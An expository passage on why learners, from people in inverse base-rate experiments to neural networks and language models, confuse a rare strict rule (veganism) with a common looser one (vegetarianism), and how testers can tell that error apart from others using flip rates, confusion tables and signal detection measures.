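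The basic exemplar model cannot explain this. A patient with B and C shares one symptom with each type of remembered patient, so the model predicts the common disease 75% of the time, matching the 3 to 1 ratio of common to rare cases. The prototype model compares the patient with one average patient per disease. Both averages are equally distant, so it predicts the two diseases equally often.

Extra attention to C only partly helps the exemplar model. The table shows how often the model chooses the common disease when B and C have equal weight, and when C has enough extra weight for the model to match a 67% preference for the rare disease on B and C together.

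| Symptoms | B and C count equally | C counts more | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 95% | mostly common |
| B and C | 75% | 33% | mostly rare |
| A, B and C | 75% | 33% | usually common |

In the last two rows, the model gives the same answer with and without A, whatever the weights, because A adds the same distance, or none, to both types of remembered patient. People often answer differently depending on whether A is present. Fixed attention weights are therefore not enough to explain people's answers, and in the leading explanations each symptom's influence depends on what the learner has come to expect.

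### How a rare sign gains its influence

John Kruschke proposed the best-known explanation in 1996. People see the common disease more often, so they first learn that symptoms A and B mean the common disease. When a patient with the rare disease has A and C, A leads them to wrongly predict the common disease. To avoid repeating the mistake, they shift attention from A to C. They come to link C strongly with the rare disease and habitually attend to C, so they predict the rare disease when C appears with B.

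This account depends on the shared symptom, and experiments have confirmed that the symptom matters. When the common and rare diseases share no symptom, people shown one symptom of each no longer favour the rare disease. A symptom therefore gains extra influence by correcting a wrong expectation, not by rarity alone.

Measurements of attention also fit this explanation. Don and colleagues describe an eye-tracking study in which people looked longer at C than at A when the two appeared together. In another study, recordings of brain activity suggested more attention to C than to B, but only when the training had included a shared symptom. Bohil, Markman and Maddox produced a similar preference without any difference in frequency by making C a serious symptom, such as paralysis, and B a mild one, such as a stuffy nose. Making B the more serious symptom could remove the usual effect even at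 a frequency ratio of 3 to 1. A symptom's prominence can evidently have some of the same effect as its rarity.

A rival explanation is that people reason by elimination. They know the common disease well, see that B and C do not match it, and choose the other one. Some brain imaging supports this, because people who chose the rare disease showed more activity related to B than to C. But if people reasoned this way, they should favour the rare disease just as strongly without a shared symptom, and they do not. Don and colleagues also questioned 30 people after the task, and only one clearly described eliminating the common disease. Of the 19 who had favoured the rare disease, 15 said they had chosen the common one, perhaps because the question reminded them of the frequencies. In another experiment, the effect disappeared when people were given a written summary of the frequencies before the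 test.

Kruschke's account requires people to make a prediction and find out it was wrong. Dome and Wills (2026) removed that step in *Errorless Irrationality*. In their first experiment, people read sentences that gave each patient's symptoms and disease together, so they had nothing to guess. At test, they chose the rare disease for B and C 67% of the time, and the common disease for A 68% of the time. In the second experiment, geometric shapes replaced the symptoms and diseases. People memorised groups of three shapes without learning that one served as a label, then completed partial groups. They chose the rarer shape for B and C 73% of the time.

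Dome and Wills explain all three procedures (with feedback, without feedback and without labels) with one neural network, OSCAR. It learns to reproduce the whole pattern, using the difference between its reproduction and the pattern as the error, so it needs no outside teacher. Symptom A appears with both diseases, so it comes to suggest both, but the common one more strongly. To classify a patient with A and C correctly, the network therefore has to learn that C counts strongly against the common disease, more strongly than B needs to count against the rare one. When B and C appear without A, the common disease is suppressed more, so the network picks the rare one.

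OSCAR still learns from errors, so the experiments rule out only the need for outside correction. When Dome and Wills compared it with three older models on data from the usual task, it tied for first place on their main measure, which also penalises a model for predicting patterns that people never show. An older attention model fitted the data better on most standard measures. OSCAR's advantage is that it can learn from the two new procedures, which the older models cannot do as they stand. Unlike them, it also reproduces the eye-tracking finding that people look more at C during training but equally at B and C in the test. It does not yet explain why brain responses to C alone are stronger than responses to B alone.

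### Which way rarity pulls

The same learner could produce the results of both the exception experiments and the disease experiments, even though those results seem to conflict. Suppose a learner sees only dairy dishes (A), each paired with the word "vegetarian" (B) or "vegan" (C). A and B together mean "allowed", and A and C together mean "forbidden". In Kruschke's account, the learner begins by approving the dish for a vegan because dairy dishes are usually allowed, which is conflation. Correcting this mistake makes "vegan" a strong sign of "forbidden". The inverse base-rate effect is therefore a sign that the learner has overcome conflation, and it gives no reason to think that people avoid conflation from the start.

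Dome and Wills excluded anyone who classified fewer than 75% of the original combinations correctly at test. A person who called every patient with A and C a case of the common disease would have scored 50% and been excluded. The rule removed 44 of 169 people in the first experiment and 85 of 171 in the second. Many of them may have been guessing or inattentive, but the rule also removed anyone who consistently conflated the two categories.

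Even after people learn the categories successfully, the rare sign does not always determine their answer. A cheese omelette with no diet named corresponds to A alone, and people would tend to approve it. An omelette for a vegetarian and a vegan to share corresponds to all three signs, and people would usually approve that too, though less consistently. They would tend to refuse a dish without dairy when the request named both diets. If these tendencies carried over, the extra influence of "vegan" would be stronger for dishes without dairy, where the ban on dairy is irrelevant, than for dishes that contain it.

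The parallel no longer holds once the learner also sees plant dishes, because "vegan" then no longer indicates refusal by itself, whereas C always indicated the rare disease. Refusal also isn't rare among the 10,000 requests, since 5,100 of them should be refused. The comparison does support one prediction from the exemplar model, that contrast pairs direct learners' attention to the detail that matters. A patient with A and B and a patient with A and C form such a pair, and people who learn from them rely heavily on C.

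Rarity is most likely to push a learner like the people in these experiments toward the common rule early in training, after a long gap, or when a case looks like many common ones. It can push the learner toward the rare category once they have repeatedly had to correct a common expectation and then see the rare sign without the feature that created that expectation. It is uncertain how far this extends to a real pair of rules. Most people in the disease experiments learned a handful of symptom combinations, with common diseases appearing three times as often as rare ones, while the ratio in the dish example is 19 to 1. One experiment, in which symptoms had overlapping ranges and were only probable signs of a disease, did not find the effect.

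The experiments used nonsense words, drawings and invented diseases, and participants answered with labels that did not permit or forbid anything. Neither disease was a stricter version of the other, and "wysezo" did not have to meet every condition for "wysero" plus one more. Students heard the same buzz when they put a word in the wrong group, whichever group they chose.

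## Mathematical analysis and controlled training of networks

In the disease experiments, the common disease was usually only three times as frequent as the rare one, and people sometimes favoured the rare one. Researchers who train networks can choose any ratio, or hold the ratio fixed and vary something else. They can also use probability theory to calculate, as a benchmark, how much frequency should affect a learner that makes the best use of its evidence.

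### How frequency enters a decision

Suppose the assistant has to work out from an unclear request whether the customer is vegetarian or vegan. Call the number of times likelier the wording is to come from a vegan the evidence ratio. Log-odds are the logarithm of one probability divided by the other. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, then gives:

log-odds of "vegan" = ln(evidence ratio) + ln(vegan requests ÷ vegetarian requests)

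With 19 vegetarian requests for each vegan one, the last term is −ln 19, or about −2.9. The evidence ratio must therefore exceed 19 before "vegan" becomes the better guess. If 40% of vegans and 2% of vegetarians write "plant-based, please", the ratio is 20, and a customer who writes it has a 51% chance of being vegan. With a ratio of 10, the chance is 34%. The ratios of independent clues multiply, so two clues with a ratio of 5 each would be enough, because together they give 25.

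An assistant that guesses "vegetarian" on weak evidence makes the fewest mistakes possible if vegans are as rare among its users as in its training data. If half of the users are vegan, its log-odds that a user is vegan will be 2.9 too low unless the developer corrects for the imbalance. Making the fewest mistakes is the wrong goal when some mistakes are worse than others. If approving cheese for a vegan is ten times as bad as refusing it to a vegetarian, the assistant should refuse once the evidence ratio passes 1.9.

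Frequency matters much less when the customer names the diet. Suppose every vegan request contains the word "vegan", and one vegetarian request in 1,000 contains it by mistake. The evidence ratio is then 1,000, and the assistant should be 98% sure the customer is vegan. Even if vegans made only 1% of the requests, it should be 91% sure.

The rarity of vegans doesn't by itself justify approving a cheese omelette for someone who says they are vegan. An assistant that approves one gives the word "vegan" too little weight. The exemplar model has the same structure, because its formula for dairy dishes is Bayes' rule with an evidence ratio of exp(D). At D = 1, the learner treats the word "vegan" as only 2.7 times as likely to come from a vegan as from a non-vegan.

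A developer who checked only the total numbers of approvals and refusals could easily miss this imbalance, because the totals are almost equal. The ratio of 19 to 1 appears only among the dairy dishes.

### When rare classes merge

A network might also fail on rare classes because of how training arranges its last layer. The earlier layers turn each input into a list of numbers, called features. The last layer holds a list of weights for each class, and the network scores a class by multiplying each feature by the matching weight and adding the results. If two classes had the same weights, they would always get the same score.

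Papyan, Han and Donoho found a regular pattern in networks trained for a long time on classes of equal size. The features of each class shrink to a single average, and the averages spread out at equal angles, as far apart as possible. The network then assigns each input to the class with the nearest average. This makes it a kind of prototype model that compares learned features instead of raw ones such as meat and dairy. If the earlier layers gave vegans' omelettes and meat dishes similar features, the network could refuse both, which the prototype model with fixed features could not do.

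Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, asked what happens when some classes are much larger than others. They kept only the network's last layer and let the features of each training example take any value, as long as the average squared lengths of the features and of the weights stayed within set limits. They then looked for the features and weights that gave the lowest loss.

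As the ratio of common to rare examples rose, the weights of the rare classes moved closer together. Past a certain ratio they became identical, which Fang and colleagues call *minority collapse*. The common classes supply nearly all of the loss, so the best arrangement uses the limited length to separate the common classes. The network then gives the rare classes the same probability as one another for every input. Fang and colleagues found the threshold numerically, and their proof covers only the limit in which the ratio grows without bound.

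They then trained two standard types of image network, VGG and ResNet, on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR10 (small photographs), which have ten classes each. The weights of the rare classes merged, but sometimes only when the ratio of common to rare images was extreme. With seven common classes, a ResNet reached full collapse at 3,000 to 1 on FashionMNIST, where each rare class had two training images, and at 5,000 to 1 on CIFAR10, where each had one.

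In another experiment, Fang and colleagues gave each rare class only five or six images and compared a balanced training set with one in which the common classes had 1,000 times as many. Networks trained on the unbalanced set were less accurate on the rare classes, even though those classes had the same number of images in both sets. A class's rarity relative to other classes can therefore lower accuracy on it, separately from any shortage of examples.

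The clothing results also hint at which classes the networks assigned the rare items to. With three rare classes, a network that recognised an item as rare but could not tell the rare classes apart would be right one time in three. The table compares that figure with the accuracy on rare classes at 1,000 to 1.

| Rare classes out of ten | Expected if rare classes merge only with each other | VGG | ResNet |
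|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14% | 15% | 31% |
| 5 | 20% | 20% | 34% |
| 3 | 33% | 17% | 6% |

With three rare classes, both networks did much worse than merging alone would predict. Fang and colleagues attribute the lowest scores to the networks putting many rare items in common classes. That error is closer to conflation than merging is, but their mathematics does not describe it.

### Why collapse is not conflation

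Collapse depends on *regularisation*, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. Fang and colleagues' cap on length has the same effect. In *Imbalance Trouble*, Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022) proved that without regularisation the rare classes move slowly closer together as the imbalance grows, but do not merge at any finite ratio. For ten classes, half of them rare, their formula gives an angle between two rare classes of 96 degrees when the data are balanced, 84 degrees at 19 to 1, and 48 degrees at 1,000 to 1.

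Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, worked out the exact threshold for a regularised version of the simplified model. If λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of examples in each rare class, the rare classes merge when

common-to-rare ratio ≥ (1 ÷ (λ√n) − number of rare classes) ÷ number of common classes

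With λ = 0.005, n = 100 and five classes of each kind, the formula gives a ratio of (20 − 5) ÷ 5 = 3. Hong and Ling trained a ResNet on CIFAR10 with these settings, and the rare classes merged at about 3 to 1, as predicted. With a penalty one-tenth as strong, the formula gives 39 to 1. Whether a ratio such as 19 to 1 is safe therefore depends on the strength of the penalty.

Hong and Ling also proved that imbalance loses its effect on this arrangement as the data grow, if the ratio stays fixed and the penalty shrinks in proportion as the data set gets larger. Denil and Trappenberg had found something similar for an older kind of classifier.

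In *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*, Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to contrastive learning, which trains a network to give matching examples similar features and other examples different ones. They considered one common class and several equally rare ones. For a widely used contrastive loss, they proved that the rare classes merge whenever the common class makes up at least 92.92% of the data, however many rare classes there are.

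The threshold is sufficient but may not be necessary. Nguyen and colleagues trained a ResNet on 2,700 images of one class and 150 of each of two others, so the common class made up only 90% of the images. The two rare classes still had almost identical features, which pointed in exactly the opposite direction to the common class's features.

This is nearly the reverse of conflation, because the rare classes merged with each other and moved as far as possible from the common one. An assistant with this fault might confuse veganism with another rare diet, but not with vegetarianism. Collapse also needs at least two rare classes. Thrampoulidis and colleagues proved that for a network with only two classes, such as "allowed" and "forbidden", and no regularisation, the balanced arrangement holds at any level of imbalance.

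The simplified model also lets features take any value regardless of the input, so it cannot represent resemblances between inputs, such as that between a vegan's omelette and a vegetarian's. It merges rare classes with common ones only when it collapses completely, which Hong and Ling found under still stronger penalties. The network then gives every input the same scores, so it can no longer tell common classes apart either.

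Real networks do mistake rare classes for common ones, even when nothing has collapsed in training. Thrampoulidis and colleagues trained networks until they classified the training images perfectly, always using 25,250 images and making five of the ten classes rare. These are the ResNet's error rates on new images from the rare classes:

| Images | 1 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.7% | 1.9% | 6.2% |
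| Clothing | 6.7% | 18.1% | 28.6% |
| Photographs | 13.8% | 58.8% | 98.1% |

At 100 to 1, the ResNet classified only 2% of the rare photographs correctly. If it had confused the five rare classes only with each other, it should have been right on about 20%, so it probably assigned most of the photographs to common classes. The same ratio did far less harm with digits, which are easier to tell apart. That fits the earlier evidence that rarity and resemblance do more damage together. However, the number of images in each rare class also fell, from about 2,500 to 50, so this experiment does not separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of having few examples.

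### Whether networks follow rules or resemblance

In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) kept the two labels equally frequent and varied which combinations of features appeared in training. One feature always determined the label, and another was irrelevant. They illustrated the method with coloured shapes, but it carries over easily to dishes.

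Suppose every dish contains dairy, so the verdict depends only on the diet, whether the dish is a pizza or an omelette. The test is always an omelette for a vegan, a combination missing from the training data.

| Condition | Training examples | Rule learner | Exemplar learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Vegetarian omelette: allow. Vegan pizza: forbid | Could go either way | Could go either way |
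| Zero shot | Vegetarian pizza: allow. Vegan pizza: forbid | Forbids | Forbids |
| Partial exposure | Same as zero shot, plus vegetarian omelette: allow | Forbids | Undecided |

In the cue-conflict condition, diet and dish predict the verdict equally well, so the test shows which feature the learner uses more easily. Dasgupta and colleagues measure this *feature-level bias* as accuracy minus 0.5. In the zero-shot condition, the learner has never seen an omelette, and both kinds of learner rely on the diet.

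Partial exposure distinguishes rule learners from exemplar learners. Pizza has received both verdicts, so a rule learner can infer that the dish is irrelevant. For an exemplar learner, the vegan's omelette resembles both a forbidden example with the same diet and an allowed one with the same ingredients. Exemplar bias is therefore measured as accuracy in zero shot minus accuracy in partial exposure. A difference of zero indicates a rule learner, and a larger difference indicates more reliance on resemblance.

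The added example, an omelette approved for a vegetarian, fits the rule the learner could already have inferred. If adding it makes the learner approve omelettes for vegans, the learner has conflated the two diets, even though neither label was rarer than the other.

Dasgupta and colleagues first checked the measure on points in a plane, using models whose behaviour they understood. A linear classifier, which can only draw a straight boundary, had no exemplar bias. Gaussian processes, which predict from similarity to stored examples, had a large exemplar bias, and giving more weight to close neighbours increased it. Neural networks fell in between, and enlarging a small network increased its bias.

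The networks also relied on resemblance in more realistic tasks. Dasgupta and colleagues trained an LSTM, a type of network that reads text in order, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. In partial exposure, reviews of one sentiment appeared with and without the word, while those of the other appeared only without it. The team also trained ResNets on photographs of faces, where blond men were the missing combination.

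| Task | Zero shot | Partial exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews containing "film" | 84% | 30% |
| Sex of blond men | 75% | 60% |
| Hair colour of blond men | 68% | 50% |

A network thus recognised blond men as men more often if its training data contained no blond women. Part of the large drop for film reviews occurred because the word "film" was easier to learn than sentiment, since accuracy in cue conflict was only 20%. However, across six pairs of facial features, the ResNets still showed exemplar bias after the researchers allowed for ease of learning, and larger ResNets showed as much of it as smaller ones.

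Dasgupta and colleagues also built a training set with the same correlation (0.58) between the irrelevant feature and the label, but with the previously missing combination making up an eighth of the data. Accuracy no longer dropped, so the correlation alone was not enough to cause the drop. In the dish example, this suggests that including some vegan omelettes marked "forbid" could prevent the error, even if most omelettes in the data are still allowed.

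The protocol tests resemblance when the labels appear equally often. It does not test strictness, and the missing combination is absent rather than rare. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that relying on resemblance is sometimes useful, because a rule learner may apply a rule too broadly when the data contain real exceptions. A learner that applies "forbid meat" to vegans makes this mistake. Conflation can therefore come from relying too much on resemblance or from a rule that is too simple.

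There is also evidence that GPT-J, a large language model, relies on resemblance. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) studied how it turns invented adjectives into nouns. English uses "-ness" for some adjectives, as in "selfishness", and "-ity" for others, as in "availability". Hofmann and colleagues fitted a rule model and an exemplar model to GPT-J's training data, then compared the two models' predictions with GPT-J's choices.

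Both models matched GPT-J's choices equally well for adjectives whose endings nearly always take the same suffix. For adjectives whose endings can take either suffix, the exemplar model matched much more closely. GPT-J's choices also depended on how often individual words appeared in its training data, even for the regular endings, as an exemplar model would predict. Neither suffix is a stricter version of the other, so these results concern only frequency and resemblance.

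### Learning the looser rule first

Two studies of small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, come closer to examining strictness. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on strings such as "aabb" and "aaabbb". Every string obeyed two rules: all the a's came before the b's, and there were equally many of each. Together, the two rules are stricter than the ordering rule alone, which also allows "aaab", the equivalent of a diagnostic case.

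Mészáros and colleagues tracked the probability that the transformer gave to every possible string of eight letters. At first it spread the probability roughly evenly. Partway through training, it favoured strings with the letters in the right order, whether or not the numbers of each letter matched. By the end, it gave almost all the probability to the string that obeyed both rules.

So the transformer went through a stage of applying the looser rule, although every string in its training data obeyed the stricter one. The stage arose without rarity or a competing set of examples. It was temporary, and the finished transformer followed both rules perfectly on ordinary prompts.

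Mészáros and colleagues attribute the order of learning to a preference for simple rules, since putting letters in order is simpler than matching their numbers. Another explanation is that the ordering rule reduces the loss more. Of the 256 possible strings of eight letters, 9 obey the ordering rule (counting those made of a single letter) and 70 have equal numbers of each letter. A model that spread its probability evenly over the permitted strings would have a loss of 5.5 (ln 256) with no rule, 4.2 with the counting rule and 2.2 with the ordering rule. Because the ordering rule is simpler and also reduces the loss more, the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

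In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) found a similar progression with three levels. They invented a language in which each sentence contains words from four broad groups in a fixed order, plus a filler word at the start or end. The last two groups divide into halves and then quarters. A word from one quarter of the third group can be followed only by words from the matching quarter of the fourth.

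Wang and colleagues saved a transformer every 1,000 steps during training and examined how its internal representations of words clustered. The broad groups were distinct by step 24,000, their halves by step 69,000 and their quarters by step 134,000. The transformer therefore over-generalised in a structured way, first treating words in the same broad group alike and then drawing finer distinctions. Some theories of how children learn language propose the opposite path, from narrow patterns to broad ones.

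The four permitted sentence patterns were equally common, so rarity did not cause the long delay. The order again matches how much each distinction helps with prediction. The halves help to predict two words in each sentence, while the quarters help with only one. Clusters of representations are indirect evidence of behaviour, because a network may use a distinction before it shows up clearly in the clusters.

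Together, these studies suggest why a network might conflate two rules for longer when the stricter one is rare. If a network first learns whatever reduces its loss most, it should learn a strict rule that rarely matters late in training. In the dish example, the vegan rule accounts for only the last 6% of the possible reduction in loss, so a network could still be using the common rule when training stops.

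Neither study tested this, but the string experiment would be easy to adapt. A researcher could mark 95% of the strings with one symbol and require only the correct order, then mark the other 5% with a different symbol and also require equal numbers. Varying the 5% share would show whether rarity lengthens the stage in which the network applies the looser rule to both kinds of string.

### Recovering an answer missing from the training labels

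If networks could only compare cases, they would still have difficulty judging a vegan's omelette whenever similar dishes had the opposite verdict. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, tested whether networks have this limit, using an extreme example in which small transformers learned to predict a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. In the main test, a cell's next value was 1 if the cell and its two neighbours contained an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise.

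Three cells can form eight patterns. Gray removed all direct feedback on one of them, so the transformer never received the correct answer for it. Under this rule, changing any single cell reverses the answer. For example, 010 gives 1, but the three patterns that differ from it by one cell (110, 000 and 011) all give 0. Gray proved that several standard methods based on similarity must therefore give the wrong answer for the pattern without feedback.

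Some transformers nevertheless got it right every time, and an analysis of two of them confirmed that they computed the rule itself. After 50 passes through the training data, only 8 of 80 runs had recovered the missing answer, but in longer runs on patterns that had failed at first, 47 of 60 succeeded.

The transformers could do this because they had to predict four steps in a row, and a wrong value for the hidden pattern caused errors in later predictions that did receive feedback. In the dish example, nobody would ever grade the assistant's verdict on a vegan's omelette, but the assistant would also have to predict how many meals customers would send back.

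Gray tested the importance of this trace on a more complicated rule with 32 patterns, 8 of them hidden:

| Training method | Average accuracy on hidden patterns | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Four steps, feeding back the predicted probabilities | 96.7% | 10 of 10 |
| Four steps, rounding each prediction to 0 or 1 first | 65.5% | 1 of 10 |
| One step | 63.1% | 0 of 10 |

Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 62.5%, so the transformers learned almost nothing about the hidden patterns from training on a single step. Rounding also made success rare, because it weakened the signal for adjusting the network's earlier predictions.

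Gray found the same ability in a task with arithmetic and logical operations whose training data left out one pair of operations. The transformers beat the similarity-based methods there too, and their output explicitly showed which operations they had identified. Requiring them to write out the intermediate steps roughly doubled their accuracy.

These results are compatible with Dasgupta and colleagues' finding that networks tend to rely on resemblance. In partial exposure, a network could fit all of its training data whether or not it used the irrelevant feature, so nothing in the data penalised reliance on resemblance. In Gray's experiments, a network that got the hidden pattern wrong kept making measurable mistakes. A network trained on the 10,000 requests falls between these two cases, because conflation is penalised, but only on one request in 100.

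## How to tell this error from other mistakes

Gray chose the rule and the training data, and could therefore check which rule each small transformer had learned. Someone who tests a finished language model usually has only its answers. If the model approves a cheese omelette for a vegan, it may have conflated vegan and vegetarian diets, but there are at least six other explanations.

| Other explanation | Test | Result that favours it over conflation |
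|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the strict rule | Ask about the rule in several ways, then put it in the prompt | The model can't answer until it has the rule |
| It did not realise that the strict rule applied | Ask which diet applies, or name the diet right beside the dish | The error disappears |
| It misread the case | List the ingredients | The error disappears |
| It is lenient in general | Ask about dishes that both rules forbid | It approves some of those too |
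| It slipped at random | Ask the same question many times | The answer varies |
| The answer key is wrong | Ask someone to judge the dish without seeing the key | That person agrees with the model |

A model that has never learned what "vegan" means may guess that it means "vegetarian". It then gives the same answers as a model that knows both rules but applies the wrong one. The difference matters because teaching the rule again may not help a model that already knows it.

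### Adding the missing information in steps

Wei, Ma and Chen (2026), in *AuDiR*, distinguished errors caused by a missing rule from errors caused by misreading the case, in models that answer questions about sound recordings. In one task, a model hears a car drive past and has to estimate its speed. Wei and colleagues first asked each question with only the recording. They then added the rule, which in the car task is the formula linking speed to the change in pitch. Finally, they added a written description of what a listener should hear, such as the two pitches.

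Gemini-3.8-flash answered 29.3% of the 201 questions correctly with only the recording, 31.3% with the rule, and 98.5% with the rule and the description. Guessing would have scored 25%. The model therefore mainly had trouble hearing the recordings. It may also have needed the rule, since Wei and colleagues never supplied the description without the rule.

The same steps apply when a vegan asks about brioche. If the model still approves it when the prompt states that vegans eat no dairy, eggs or honey, but rejects it when the prompt lists the ingredients, the model probably lacked or failed to use the fact that brioche contains butter and eggs.

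The written rule could also help by drawing attention to a diet the model already understood. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) helps separate this effect from that of supplying missing information. It tests language models on words that a document uses in a special sense, such as a contract in which "Trademarks" means only the names on an attached list. On 761 questions about made-up workplace vocabularies, DeepSeek V4 Flash was right 69.9% of the time without a definition and 96.6% with the correct one. When it first wrote its own explanation of the word, its accuracy was only 70.8%, because this fixed 86 errors but caused 79 new ones. Since thinking about the word helped so little, most of the benefit of the correct definition came from information the model lacked.

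A model may also miss a rule because the rule was never in its input. Many systems search a long document and give the model only a few passages. In Wu and Xiao's tests on contracts, those passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time.

Random slips are easier to identify because they are unlikely to repeat. Wu and Xiao took the 229 questions that DeepSeek V4 Flash had answered wrongly and asked each one ten more times. On 93 of them, the model gave the same wrong answer every time. The most common of the ten answers was still wrong on 142. If a model approves an omelette ten times out of ten, the error is probably not a random slip, but ignorance, misreading and leniency would repeat as well. On questions where a familiar word had a special meaning, the model's stated confidence distinguished wrong answers from right ones no better than chance.

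A verdict that looks lenient may also follow a rule's purpose instead of its wording. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) found that both wording and purpose affected the judgments of people and of four language models. In one of their stories, a restaurant bans dogs so that unruly pets won't disturb customers. A blind man who brings a well-trained guide dog breaks the wording of the rule but not its purpose. Similarly, a model that approves honey for a vegan might be reasoning about harm to animals rather than confusing veganism with vegetarianism. The clearest test cases therefore violate both the wording and the purpose of the strict rule.

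Nunes and colleagues also wrote new stories after the models' training cutoff, and wording and purpose still mattered. New dishes would help here too, because a model may have memorised that vegans don't eat omelettes without being able to apply the rule to an unfamiliar dish.

### Changing only the name of the rule

The most direct test for conflation is to measure the flip rate. The tester takes 100 dairy dishes and asks the model whether a vegetarian can eat each one, then whether a vegan can, changing nothing else in the prompt. The flip rate is the share of the 100 pairs in which the model approves the dish for the vegetarian and rejects it for the vegan. Because the ingredients are the same in both prompts, a model cannot score well just by recognising suspicious dishes.

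Some verdicts change by chance, so the tester also needs to repeat identical prompts. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) did this with five models that judge whether an AI agent's actions were safe. Repeating a prompt changed between 0.7% and 6.8% of verdicts, depending on the model. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, and 515 of the 516 changes went from "unsafe" to "safe", as expected.

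Rewording the policy without changing its meaning also changed some verdicts. Moving the exceptions to the front changed DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts more often than repetition did, by 9.1 percentage points. GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts after each kind of rewording, but repetition alone accounted for most of that. A flip rate of a few percent is therefore weak evidence that a model distinguishes two rules. Weng and colleagues also counted changes over all cases, including those with the same correct verdict under both policies, so 71% is not necessarily better than 32%.

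In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a measure closer to the flip rate. They showed models the same image under different content policies and counted a pair of verdicts as correct only if both were right. Several models did badly on pairs despite a reasonable F1, which combines the share of forbidden images a model blocks with the share of its blocks that are justified. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had an F1 of 61% but a pair score of 2.4%.

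A model that blocked everything would do about as well. Its pair score would be zero, and its F1 would be 67% if half of the images should be blocked. Qwen3.5-0.8B had the opposite tendency. It correctly blocked very little, with an F1 of 3.9%, but its pair score was almost the same, at 1.8%. The pair scores show that neither model used the policy much.

In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took cases that broke a rule on a written list and removed only that rule, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its verdict correctly in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B, which was specially trained to apply written policies, did so in only 36%, although it was the most accurate of the three in another of their tests. When they removed the whole list, all three called almost everything safe. DynaGuard's verdicts therefore depended much more on whether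 it had a list of rules than on whether the list contained the relevant rule.

All three studies changed the text of a policy in the prompt. Changing only "vegetarian" to "vegan" is a different test, because the model has to supply both rules from what it learned in training. A low score in the three studies shows that a model used written rules poorly, but does not show that it had learned two rules and confused them.

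### Which rule the verdicts match

The flip rate shows whether the named rule affects the verdict, but a model with a flip rate of zero may be applying the vegetarian rule or simply approving everything. Adding a few other dishes can distinguish these possibilities. A gluten-free diet is useful for comparison because it has little in common with vegetarianism:

| What the model does | Cheese omelette | Plain wheat bread | Steak |
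|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the vegetarian rule | approve | approve | refuse |
| Applies the vegan rule | refuse | approve | refuse |
| Applies the gluten-free rule | approve | refuse | approve |
| Approves everything | approve | approve | approve |

The tester asks about many such sets of three dishes under each diet and records which rule the verdicts match. The result is a *confusion table*, whose rows give the correct rule and whose columns give the rule the model seems to have used. With 100 sets for each diet, a model that conflates vegan with vegetarian might produce these invented figures:

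| Diet named | Matches vegetarian | Matches vegan | Matches gluten-free | Matches none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian | 96 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Vegan | 70 | 25 | 0 | 5 |
| Gluten-free | 2 | 0 | 94 | 4 |

A model that conflates the two rules should err mainly by applying the common rule in place of the strict one, and here those errors outnumber the reverse by 70 to 1. If the model only mixed up the two words, it would make both errors at similar rates. If it approved nearly everything, most of its answers would fall in the last column.

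### Leniency and the ability to tell cases apart

A model can approve many forbidden dishes because it cannot tell them from permitted ones, or because it refuses only when the evidence is very strong. *Signal detection theory*, a standard method in psychology, measures these two causes separately. It assumes that the amount of evidence for refusal varies across cases along a bell curve, and that the model refuses once the evidence passes a threshold.

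The calculation uses two shares, the share of forbidden cases that the model refuses (H) and the share of permitted cases that it refuses (F). The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) = 0, z(10%) = −1.28 and z(1%) = −2.33. Then:

- sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)
- leniency = −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2

Suppose two models judge 100 cases that they should forbid and 100 that they should allow:

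| | Forbids, of 100 to forbid | Forbids, of 100 to allow | Sensitivity | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1.28 |
| Model B | 50 | 1 | 2.33 | 1.16 |

The two models are about equally lenient, but only Model B's refusals depend on the diet. If the same 100 dairy dishes are requested first for vegans and then for vegetarians, Model A refuses equally often both times. Model B refuses more often for vegans, but still too rarely.

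The remedies therefore differ. If the models also score how strongly they favour refusal, a developer could lower the threshold for refusing until leniency is zero. Model B would then refuse 88% of the dishes for vegans and 12% for vegetarians. Model A would refuse half of the dishes for each group, so it needs to learn the distinction or give it more weight.

Many real judges fall between the two. A judge that accepted 96% of valid feedback and caught 25% of invalid feedback would have a leniency of 1.21 and a sensitivity of 1.08. Those percentages are the limits that Jain and colleagues reported for most of their models.

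These figures also show why a tester should count flips in both directions. If Model A refuses the same 10 dishes for both groups, its flip rate is zero. If it refuses 10 dishes for vegans and a different 10 for vegetarians, its flip rate is 10%, but another 10% of the pairs flip the wrong way. Subtracting the second rate from the first leaves zero. Model B's flip rate is 49% or 50%, with at most one flip in the wrong direction.

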